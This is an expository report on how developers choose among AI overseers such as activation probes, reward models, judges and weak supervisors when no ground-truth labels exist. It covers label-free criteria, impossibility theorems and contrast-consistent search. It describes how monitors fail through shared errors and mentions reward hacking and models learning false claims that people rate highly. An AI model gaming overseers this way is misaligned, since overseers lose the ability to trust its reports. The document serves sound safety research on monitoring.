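# Choosing among AI overseers without ground-truth labels

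## The problem of choosing an overseer without labels

An overseer is a model, or a readout from a model, that scores or checks the outputs of an AI system. Developers use overseers to filter training data, supply the reward signal in training, rank finished models and monitor deployed systems for misconduct. They usually have several candidates, such as one judge model under different prompts or classifiers from different training runs. Developers ordinarily choose by testing every candidate on items with known correct verdicts and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Often nobody knows the correct verdicts, so the developer has to use a measure that can be computed without them, such as how often a candidate agrees with the others or with itself, and hope that it rises with accuracy.

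One of the four kinds of candidate overseer is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour, and the probes check for that signal while the model runs.

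A reward model takes a question and a response and returns a single score, which developers use to train or filter another model. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to see how much six answers to each of 650 questions differed in quality. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare responses. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade the advice that small models give to dental hygiene students.

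The remaining kind uses two models. A weak supervisor labels the data, and a more capable model, the strong student, trains on those labels. For example, a small model might mark several thousand solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, and a larger one might learn to grade from those marks. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai explain in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) that this is because the student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The developer may be choosing the supervisor, the student, or both.

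Laboratories already run such overseers on their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activations has become more urgent because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Evaluating these monitors is hard because a person cannot tell the right verdict by looking at a vector of activations. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are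 new and that the field has a poor understanding of their limits.

### Why the labels are missing

A ground-truth label is the correct verdict on an item, known independently of any candidate overseer. Such labels are sometimes too expensive to collect. Feng and colleagues built a test suite for judges that requires 19,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They estimate that human annotators would cost about $81,981 and take 100 days, even reading around the clock at 260 tokens (word fragments) a minute. A cheap commercial model makes the same comparisons in under an hour for less than $7. Labels are even harder to get in specialist fields. In the dental hygiene case, the people qualified to grade the coaching model are the overstretched teachers whose workload it is meant to reduce.

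Other tasks are too hard for human graders, whatever the budget. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study ways to get truthful answers from models on such tasks. They point out that a model trained on human labels can copy human mistakes, or learn to make false claims that people rate highly. One application they propose is catching AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Hiring more annotators does not help there, because they would miss the same violations.

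Failures can also be too rare to sample reliably. If one command sequence in a hundred is malicious and a developer pays for labels on a hundred random ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them is malicious. The sample then gives no information about which candidate would catch a malicious sequence. Canavan and colleagues deliberately built training sets with this problem, making 99% or all of the command sequences safe.

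Some questions have no single right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with normative political claims, for which the appropriate output is an intermediate score rather than a confident "true" or "false". Even when a right answer presumably exists, people may not agree on it. Feng and colleagues showed each pair of similarly good answers to two graduate-level annotators, in opposite orders, and the two verdicts differed in about a third of cases. A developer who treats either person's verdict as ground truth therefore adds a lot of noise to the test.

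### The choice, stated formally

Let *h*₁, …, *h*ₘ be the candidates and *U* a set of unlabelled inputs. A selection criterion *c* gives each candidate a number *c*(*h*, *U*), computed from outputs on *U*, and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest number:

*ĥ* = the *h*ᵢ that maximises *c*(*h*ᵢ, *U*)

Where a low number is the good one, as with a loss, it goes in with a minus sign. Some criteria also need the other candidates' outputs, or a second run of the same candidate; the notation leaves that implicit. Write *a*(*h*) for a candidate's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth. The measure of success is selection regret:

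*R* = maxᵢ *a*(*h*ᵢ) − *a*(*ĥ*)

This is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the one the developer kept. Zero means that the criterion led the developer to the best candidate, and 0.1 means that the developer kept one that is ten percentage points less accurate.

*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up for a related problem. Its candidates are image-classification programs, most of them written by AI agents, rather than overseers, but the difficulty is the same. The agents found strong programs, but when the feedback score that had guided the search was used to pick one, performance dropped by as much as 47%. The paper also found that label-free metrics select well where their assumptions hold. However, checking those assumptions tends to require labels too.

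Selecting without labels can work better than selecting with labels that contain errors. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares min-V, a criterion that uses no validation labels, with ordinary validation on held-out data with noisy labels. Across four comparisons, min-V had a regret of 0.0010 to 0.0037 in test error, compared with 0.0031 to 0.0136 for validation with noisy labels.

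Computing *R* requires the accuracies, and therefore labels. Researchers therefore measure regret on labeled tasks, hide the labels from the criterion, and argue that the result carries over to unlabeled tasks. Canavan and colleagues think the usual test sets make this step look safer than it is. Those sets often contain no feature more prominent to the model than truth, they hold equal numbers of right and wrong items, and every item has a definite answer. Real tasks may have none of these properties, and if a method fails on them, researchers have no labels to detect the failure.

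### Choosing, estimating, combining and training

Choosing an overseer requires only knowing how the candidates rank in accuracy. If every candidate's accuracy fell by twenty percentage points, the choice and the regret would stay the same. This makes choosing easier than estimating accuracy, but a criterion can rank the candidates perfectly without showing whether the best one is good enough to use. For example, if the best judge in a pool answers 55% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a perfect criterion selects a judge that is only slightly better than random guessing.

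DeShong and colleagues compared three judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones. They kept a local judge if its marks resembled the commercial judges' marks about as closely as the commercial judges' marks resembled each other. Two of the three passed on six of seven metrics. No dental hygiene expert has graded the responses, so the pipeline narrowed the field for a future expert review. DeShong and colleagues describe the result as screening, not validation.

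Estimating means putting a figure on each candidate's accuracy. This gives more information than only choosing a candidate, because good estimates also show which one to choose. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this with 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. It fits a statistical model of how the classifiers' scores vary with the true class, uses that model to infer the probable class of each unlabelled example, and computes every classifier's accuracy against those inferred classes. This cut the estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled examples alone.

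Combining keeps several candidates and merges their verdicts. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* infers each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves and gives the more reliable judges more weight. Nobody wins in that procedure; its output is a ranking of the models under evaluation. A combination can also outdo each of its members, which a choice among them by definition cannot. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three weaker judges reversed itself on 11.6% of the easier answer pairs, against 13.3% for the steadiest single member. (That is a gain in steadiness. Whether accuracy rose with it is a further question.)

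A developer can train probes as overseers by minimising a label-free loss, then use the same loss to choose among them. By then, training has pushed all of them towards a good score. When a developer instead trains a student overseer on a supervisor's labels, the supervisor's usefulness does not depend only on its accuracy. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

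### Five criteria on ten answers

Five families of criteria account for most attempts to choose without labels:

- Unsupervised loss is the value of a training objective that anyone can compute without labels, and lower is better.
- Agreement is the share of items on which two candidates give the same verdict, averaged over the other candidates when there are more than two.
- Stability is how little a candidate's verdicts change when someone reruns, retrains or resamples it.
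- Logical consistency is how well verdicts on related items obey rules such as negation (of two contradictory answers, only one can be right) or transitivity (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z).
- Mutual predictability is how much some of a candidate's verdicts help to predict the rest.

All of them have been used in practice. The best-known unsupervised loss for probes is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which rewards confident and opposite scores for a statement and its negation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use another in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description, and they optimise only the reconstruction. Although this objective doesn't directly reward true descriptions, they found the descriptions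 informative enough to use in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and checked the findings by independent methods.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests agreement as one basis for selecting a panel of judges. Feng and colleagues measure whether a judge's verdict is stable when the order of two answers is swapped, and they measure logical consistency by counting how many verdicts would have to change to give a coherent ranking. Internal coherence maximisation uses mutual predictability, searching for a set of true/false labels that are consistent and predictable from one another according to a language model.

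A made-up example shows how much the criteria's results can differ. Judges A, B and C each grade the same ten answers as right (R) or wrong (W). Each of the five questions has two contradictory answers, and the first is always correct, so a perfect judge would mark every pair R W. The correct answer is longer for questions 1 to 3 and shorter for questions 4 and 5.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
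|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | R W | R W | R W | R R | W W |
| Judge B | R R | R R | R R | R R | R W |
| Judge C | R W | R W | R W | W R | W R |

We can compute agreement and logical consistency from this table. For stability, we assume that on a second run A changes two verdicts, C changes one and B changes none. For mutual predictability, we guess each verdict from the majority of the same judge's verdicts on the other answers of the same type, long or short, and count the correct guesses.

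The loss is computed from probabilities, so suppose A gives 0.95 and 0.05 on the first three questions, 0.55 for both answers to question 4, and 0.45 for both answers to question 5. B gives 0.9 for every R and 0.1 for its one W, and C gives 0.6 and 0.4. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities for the two answers to a question, a loss in the style of CCS is (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)², averaged over the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one, and the second penalises hedging between the two answers.

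| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised loss (lower is better) | **0.11** | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Agreement with the other two | **70%** | 50% | 60% |
| Stability | 8 of 10 | **10 of 10** | 9 of 10 |
| Logical consistency | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | **5 of 5** |
| Mutual predictability | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | **10 of 10** |
| Accuracy (hidden from the developer) | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

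A developer who chooses by loss or agreement keeps A, with no regret. Choosing by stability leads to B, and the last two criteria lead to C, each with a regret of 0.2. B is stable because it marks nearly every answer right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a similar gap in real judges, whose scores can be highly repeatable but agree little with human ratings. C always marks the longer answer right, a rule that is perfectly consistent whether or not length is related to correctness.

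None of this supports loss and agreement. Suppose the second answers to questions 4 and 5 were the correct ones. Every label-free score in the table would stay the same, but C would now be right on all ten answers, A still on eight and B on four. Li and Cai prove a similar result for weak supervisors, in which two situations with identical unlabelled data require opposite choices.

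## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

Judges A and B in the ten-answer example give different verdicts on four of the ten answers. A developer can count these disputes without any labels, and the count limits how much a wrong choice between the two judges can cost. On the six answers where they agree, A and B are both right or both wrong, so those answers cannot separate them. On each disputed answer exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of answers in dispute and *p* the share of disputes in which A is right. Then

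*a*(A) − *a*(B) = *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*

With *d* at 40%, the gap can be anything from −40 to +40 percentage points. Under the labels in the example, A is right in three of the four disputes and leads by 20 points. A would be right in all four and lead by 40 if the second answers to questions 4 and 5 were correct, and B would be right in all four and lead by 40 if the second answers to questions 1 to 3 were correct instead. A thousand unlabelled items are enough to estimate *d* to within about three points, but unlabelled data on its own gives no information about *p*.

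The regret from choosing between two candidates is therefore at most their rate of disagreement. This bound still holds with more than two possible verdicts, because a disputed item that both candidates get wrong adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. In a larger pool, the regret from keeping one candidate is at most its largest disagreement with any of the others, which is 40 percentage points for A and 60 for both B and C. A developer can keep A to limit the worst-case regret, but the lower bound is not evidence that A is accurate.

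A small bound on regret in accuracy can also mislead, because accuracy counts every item equally. Suppose monitor X flags 1% of command sequences as malicious and monitor Y flags none. They agree on the other 99%, so the regret is at most one percentage point whichever monitor the developer keeps. But nearly everything the developer cares about is in the disputed 1%. If those sequences are malicious, Y misses attacks that X catches, and if they are harmless, all of X's flags are false alarms.

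### Disagreement as a distance

Schuurmans and Southey (2002), in *Metric-Based Methods for Adaptive Model Selection and Regularization*, treat disagreement as a distance between functions. For classifiers, the distance *d*(*f*, *g*) is the share of inputs on which *f* and *g* differ. For numerical predictions it is the root mean squared difference. The error of *f* is then its distance from the truth. Unlabelled data gives the distances between candidates, and only labels give the distances to the truth, but the triangle inequality connects the two:

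error(*f*) + error(*g*) ≥ *d*(*f*, *g*)

|error(*f*) − error(*g*)| ≤ *d*(*f*, *g*)

The lower line restates the disagreement bound. The upper line shows that two candidates far apart cannot both be accurate. A and B differ on 40% of answers, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 20%. Candidates that are close together can still both be far from the truth.

Schuurmans and Southey built a selection method, TRI, on the upper line. They fit polynomials of rising degree to the same few labelled points. Training error falls as the degree rises, so choosing by training error always selects the most complicated curve. TRI checks each curve against all the simpler ones. If two curves' training errors sum to less than the distance between the curves on unlabelled inputs, at least one of those training errors must be lower than the curve's true error. TRI attributes this to the more complicated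 curve and rejects it. It then selects the most complicated curve that passes every check.

In one experiment the target was a step function with a little noise, and TRI had 30 labelled points and 200 unlabelled ones. Over 1,000 trials, the median error of the curve it chose was 1.08 times that of the best curve available, compared with 1.17 for ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the labelled points for testing. The gap was far larger in the worst cases, where the error was 2.18 times the best for TRI and 643 times for cross-validation. On the basis of similar results, *Extensions to Metric-Based Model Selection* (Bengio and Chapados, 2003) describes the improvements from metric-based methods as often very significant.

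TRI uses labels to check training errors and an order of trust among candidates, both of which a developer choosing among judges may lack. The order of trust exists because a simple curve has less freedom to fit noise than a complicated one. Five judge prompts have no such order, so a large distance between two of them shows that something is wrong but not which prompt is at fault. TRI also requires the labelled and unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution, as Schuurmans, Southey and colleagues note in *Metric-Based Approaches for Semi-Supervised Regression and Classification*.

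### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

The disagreement bound leaves open whether a cleverer calculation on the same outputs could find the winner. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that none can do so without outside help. Their setting is a panel of judges that give numerical scores to responses. They write the score that judge *j* gives to response *a* for prompt *x* as

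score*ⱼ*(*x*, *a*) = *q*(*x*, *a*) + *bⱼ*(*x*) + *eⱼ*(*x*, *a*)

Here *q* is the true quality of the response. The offset *bⱼ* is how generous judge *j* is on that prompt as a whole, and it does not affect which response comes out on top. The error *eⱼ* is whatever remains, and it averages zero over the responses to a prompt because the offset absorbs any average. The argument then takes four steps:

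1. Pick any function *h*(*x*, *a*) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt.
2. Replace the true quality *q* with *q* + *h*.
3. Replace every judge's error *eⱼ* with *eⱼ* − *h*. The new errors still average zero, so they are as legitimate as the old ones.
4. Add up the new terms. The two *h*s cancel, and every judge gives every response exactly the score it gave before.

Disagreement also stays the same, because the difference between two judges' errors, (*eⱼ* − *h*) − (*eₖ* − *h*), is still *eⱼ* − *eₖ*. Only the error that all the judges share changes. Any selection criterion computed from the scores has the same value under both accounts of quality, so it cannot be used to tell which account is right.

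Suppose judge D scores a short answer 5 and a long answer 7, and judge E scores them 4 and 8. All offsets are zero. Each row below reproduces these four scores exactly.

| True quality (short, long) | D's errors | E's errors | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | D is perfect |
| 4, 8 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | E is perfect |
| 7, 5 | −2, +2 | −3, +3 | Both prefer the worse answer |

For any judge in a panel, setting *h* equal to that judge's own error gives an account of quality that fits all the scores and on which the judge makes no errors beyond its offset. The last row shows what a shared bias towards long answers would look like. Li and Cai's two situations with identical data are a version of the same problem for weak supervisors.

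Most choices of *h* are absurd, and some would make gibberish the best response to every prompt. A developer is right to reject those, but doing so relies on knowledge about good answers that is not in the scores. The proposition allows for such knowledge, since it rules out identification only where there is no external anchor and no further structural assumption. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search for high-scoring responses can exploit the shared error, which the section on reward models covers.

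### Each criterion as an assumption

If outputs alone cannot identify the best candidate, a criterion that works must add an assumption about how correct verdicts relate to the data. Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, express such assumptions in a general form called compatibility. They define a function χ(*f*, *x*) between 0 and 1 that measures how well a hypothesis *f* fits the assumption on input *x*. The compatibility of *f* with the data is the average of χ over the inputs. One minus that average is an "unlabeled error rate", which measures how unreasonable *f* looks before anyone has seen a label.

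One of their examples assumes that a good boundary between two classes does not cut through a cluster of data points, so χ rises with the distance of *x* from the boundary. In another, called co-training, each input has two parts, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links to it. A separate classifier labels each part, and χ is 1 where the two classifiers agree and 0 where they don't. The CCS-style loss in the ten-answer example has the same structure, with a pair of contradictory answers as the input and a penalty in place of χ.

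Balcan and Blum name two conditions for unlabelled data to help. The true function must satisfy the assumption, and the data must be such that few other functions do. If the points are spread evenly through a ball, there are no clusters for a decision boundary to avoid, so the cluster assumption rules out nothing, even if true. The second condition also fails in the example with judge C, because a perfect judge would be fully consistent, but so is C, which only prefers longer answers.

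The five criteria from the previous section can be set out in these terms:

| Criterion | Assumption that breaks the tie | A rival that it fails to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised loss | Truth fits the training objective better than any other feature | Another feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation |
| Agreement | Candidates make their mistakes on different items | A mistake that most candidates share |
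| Stability | Accurate candidates vary less than inaccurate ones | A fixed habit, such as marking everything right |
| Logical consistency | Wrong verdicts break the rules more often than right ones | A coherent false rule, such as preferring length |
| Mutual predictability | Correct labels predict one another better than incorrect ones | Another concept that sorts the items as neatly |

Balcan and Blum use compatibility to shorten the list of hypotheses, then use labelled examples to choose from those that remain. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, similarly describes the benefit as restricting the space of hypotheses, which reduces the variance of training. A developer who selects an overseer by the criterion alone skips the labelled step, so the choice depends entirely on the assumption.

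Under strong assumptions, unlabelled data can nearly do that. If positive examples come from one bell-shaped cloud of points and negative examples from another, enough unlabelled data recovers both clouds, and labels are needed only to tell which is which. Balcan and Blum show that co-training can learn a pair of linear classifiers from a single labelled example if the two parts of each input are independent given the label. Shanmugam and colleagues apply the two-cloud assumption to classifiers' scores in the theory behind their accuracy estimates. Their bound on the estimation error gets tighter with more unlabelled data and with more distance between the clouds. The clouds are further apart when the classifiers are more accurate, so the guarantee is weakest for a pool of poor classifiers.

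Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, give conditions under which disagreement reveals errors. They train an ensemble of models to check a given classifier, and count an item as a mistake when most of the ensemble disagrees with the classifier. This works if the ensemble is right wherever the classifier is right, and if on the classifier's mistakes the ensemble's members are either right or scattered among different answers. Chen and colleagues expect the first condition to hold in practice because the ensemble and the classifier learn from the same labelled data. The second is harder to meet because the ensemble's members can repeat the classifier's mistakes, which makes the accuracy estimate too high. They therefore retrain the ensemble repeatedly so that it disagrees on the items already flagged. This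 method gave state-of-the-art results across 59 tasks, and on one set of wildlife photographs it cut the estimation error by at least 70% relative to existing methods.

### Disentangled representations

Other parts of machine learning have faced the same choice for years, with far more candidates than a developer of overseers usually has. One is the study of networks that compress an image into a few numbers. These numbers form a disentangled representation if each one tracks a single feature of the scene, such as colour, size or position. Researchers hoped to get such representations by training on unlabelled images with suitable penalties.

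Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that unlabelled images cannot guarantee this. If the images come from two or more independent hidden factors, **z**, then infinitely many one-to-one transformations *f* mix all the factors together while giving *f*(**z**) exactly the same probability distribution as **z**. In the simplest case, a round cloud of points in two dimensions looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, but each new coordinate mixes both old ones. The original factors and the mixed ones can therefore produce the same images, and a representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other. Here *f* plays the same role as *h* does for Afrin and Shihab.

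Real images may have structure that rules out the mixed-up worlds, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets where the true factors were known. They then checked whether scores available without labels, such as image reconstruction error or the training objective, correlated with six measures of disentanglement. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that using these scores to select models was unlikely to succeed.

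The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%; the random seed accounted for the rest. This limited the use of labels from elsewhere, which could help choose settings but could not separate a lucky run from an unlucky one. When Locatello and colleagues used labels to choose a method and penalty strength, the choice at least matched a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure with a new seed. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed as well.

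Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, replied with a criterion that relies on the extra assumption that disentangled models resemble one another, while entangled models differ in how they are entangled. They train many copies of a model from different seeds and score each copy by how closely its numbers match those of the others, ignoring order and sign. The assumption comes from earlier theory about these networks, which suggests that quirks of their training push them towards one set of factors. The criterion is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem covers arbitrary models, while the assumption concerns only one family.

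Across 3,600 models trained on two data sets whose true factors were known, the label-free ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings based on labels. This rose to 0.60 when Duan and colleagues also compared each model with copies trained under other settings. The label-based rankings had an average correlation of only 0.67 with each other, so the label-free ranking agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the Locatello study, confirms that label-based measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion cannot find one good model among many bad ones, because no other model resembles it, and that it tends to favour models that learn only some of the factors but represent those cleanly.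 *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still called selection without supervision an open problem and proposed another label-free ranking.

### Outlier detectors

An outlier detector gives each item in a data set a score for how unusual it is. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) created 297 candidate detectors by running eight algorithms under many settings, then tested seven families of label-free strategies for choosing among them on 39 data sets. It measured success by average precision, which is high when the true outliers get the highest scores.

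Three of the strategies evaluate each detector on its own. One of them favours detectors whose scores fall into two tight, well-separated groups. None of the three did significantly better than picking a detector at random, even though Ma and colleagues gave the grouping strategy the true number of outliers. The grouping strategy can favour a useless detector, because one that assigned 0 or 1 to each item by coin toss would have perfectly separated groups.

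The other four strategies compare detectors with each other, and all of them beat random choice, which had a mean average precision of 0.342. Duan and colleagues' method, adapted to this task, reached 0.384 in its best version, and a simpler rule that keeps the detector most similar to all the rest reached 0.404. But isolation forest, one of the eight algorithms, had a mean of 0.399 with its settings chosen at random. A developer could have trained that one detector, skipped the other 296, and done about as well as with any of the selection strategies. Isolation forest was only about equal to the 84th best candidate on each data set, so better detectors were available, but the strategies could not find them.

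The result suggests that a criterion for selecting overseers should have to beat a well-tried default candidate, which is a harder test than beating random choice. The default is the right comparison because a developer can use it without building a pool of candidates.

### Domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data of one kind, such as product photographs, and has to work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as webcam pictures. To choose among versions of the classifier, researchers use scores called validators, which need no labels from the new kind of data. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested 35 validator variants on a million checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from ten algorithms and 31 tasks.

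Even when each algorithm was paired with the validator whose ranking best matched true accuracy, the selected models' average accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points below that of models selected with labels. This comparison favours the validators, because finding the best one for each algorithm itself required labels. On some tasks the selected models were less accurate than the classifier before any adaptation. In one transfer from webcam pictures to product photographs, the unadapted classifier was 71.5% accurate, while the models chosen for one algorithm averaged 45.4%.

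The study also shows why a good overall correlation is not enough. A developer keeps only the candidate with the top score, so a criterion fails if it puts a useless checkpoint first, even if it ranks a million others correctly. On one task, a validator had a respectable rank correlation of 0.585 with accuracy, but the least accurate checkpoints got the highest scores. Confidence can mislead in a similar way, because accurate classifiers tend to be confident, but so is a classifier that has collapsed and puts every picture in the same class. The correlations reported by Duan and colleagues call for the same caution, since a correlation of 0.6 across all models doesn't show how good the top-ranked model is.

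A follow-up, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), combines several validators and tests the approach on brain scans and chest X-rays from different sources. For each algorithm and each of 13 validators, the method takes the best-scoring checkpoint. It averages the predictions of all these checkpoints to get a reference verdict on every image, then selects the checkpoint that agrees most with the reference. Over seven transfers, the selected checkpoints averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best individual validator and 90.8% for selection with labels.

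When Xiong and colleagues let each validator choose from all algorithms at once, most of the gain disappeared, and the gap went back up to 9.1 points. They suggest that a validator may then favour algorithms whose training objective resembles the validator itself. The same bias could arise if a developer trains probes on an unsupervised loss and then uses that loss to rank them against probes trained in other ways.

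### How far the comparison with overseers goes

In all three fields, the task is to choose one candidate from a pool using a score computed without labels. In outlier detection and medical imaging, criteria that compare candidates with each other did better than those that examine each one alone. This is some evidence for trying agreement first with overseers, but the approach depends on the candidates making different mistakes. Ma and colleagues' pool contained eight quite different algorithms, whereas five prompts for the same language model are likely to have much more in common.

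The size of the pool also matters. Among thousands of checkpoints, a few are likely to score high for a bad reason, and selecting by score picks them. A developer comparing five judges runs less of this risk than one who trains probes on every layer of a model with dozens of seeds, which is much closer to what Locatello and colleagues did.

The impossibility theorem for disentanglement applies less directly to choosing an overseer. Duan and colleagues point out that colour can be split into hue and saturation or into red, green and blue, and neither is wrong, so the target of disentanglement is partly a matter of convention, whereas the validity of a proof is not. Knowing what makes a proof valid can exclude many of the rival worlds that the theorem allows, but it does not exclude a mistake that every candidate makes. Domain adaptation is easier than choosing an overseer without labels because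 it starts with a fully labelled task that resembles the new one. Accuracy on that original task was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms that Musgrave and colleagues tested.

Choosing an overseer is harder in one respect than choosing a classifier for chest X-rays, because a hospital's choice of classifier does not change the X-rays. When a developer uses an overseer to train another model, that model's outputs shift towards whatever the overseer scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, so a disagreement rate measured before training may no longer hold afterwards.

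## Choosing probes by an unsupervised loss

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the source of the loss in the ten-answer example, trains a probe to classify statements as true or false without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based the method on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features inside a language model to have this structure. If they were right, a probe whose outputs closely fit the structure is probably separating true statements from false ones.

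### How contrast-consistent search works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", exactly one of the two texts is true. Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word, and a probe could give confident, opposite outputs just by detecting it. To remove this difference, subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
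4. Train a probe that computes *p* = σ(**θ** · **x** + *b*), where **x** is the normalised activation, **θ** is a list of weights, *b* is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **θ** and *b* to minimise the loss.
5. Repeat the training from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

If the probe gives *p*⁺ to the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ to the "No" text, the loss for that pair is

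*L* = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" for the question about cats. The consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25. The first probe's average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is 0.75, so it answers "Yes".

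Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.10 but changes the average to 0.25 and the answer to "No". The loss therefore does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Someone has to decide this separately by choosing the probe's sign.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose where to attach the probe. Some of their models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output, and they used whichever generally gave the lower loss. For a model called UnifiedQA this was the encoder, which was a good choice. When they put a series of absurd answers before the questions, the encoder probes were 83.8% accurate, while the decoder probes fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

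### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that truth is not special under this loss. Let *h* be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It need not have anything to do with the answer, and could be 1 whenever the question contains the letter k. Now take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*:

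- The consistency term is (*h* + (1 − *h*) − 1)² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The probe's answer is ½(*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)) = *h*.

The probe gives the same answers as the arbitrary rule and has the lowest possible loss, zero. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such rules, including one that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong, and they all have the same loss.

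A second theorem extends the result to probes that aren't certain. For any probe and any yes-or-no feature, another probe has the same loss and gives answers that match the feature. The proof uses a symmetrical version of the confidence term, but the swap in the cats example shows the idea. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on any set of questions reverses the answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged.

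A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe tracks truth rather than another feature that takes opposite values on the two texts. But the theorems prove only that low-loss probes for such features exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not be linear, and that training may never find them.

### What linear probes and salience rule out

Defenders of CCS can point out that a linear probe can only use features that lie along a direction in the model's activations, and "contains the letter k" may not be one of them. Burns (2022) argues more generally that deep learning has special structure that unsupervised methods can exploit.

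Requiring a probe to be linear rules out little when there are few contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that probing data sets can easily have fewer examples than an activation has dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, the model they probe, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, while 600 pairs supply only 1,200 activations. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any assignment of "Yes" and "No" to the 600 questions, with confident, opposite outputs for the two activations in each pair. A developer who selects probes by loss should therefore compute the loss on new pairs, which also need no labels. Probes that track a feature the model represents will still have a low loss on those pairs, unlike probes that fit an arbitrary assignment.

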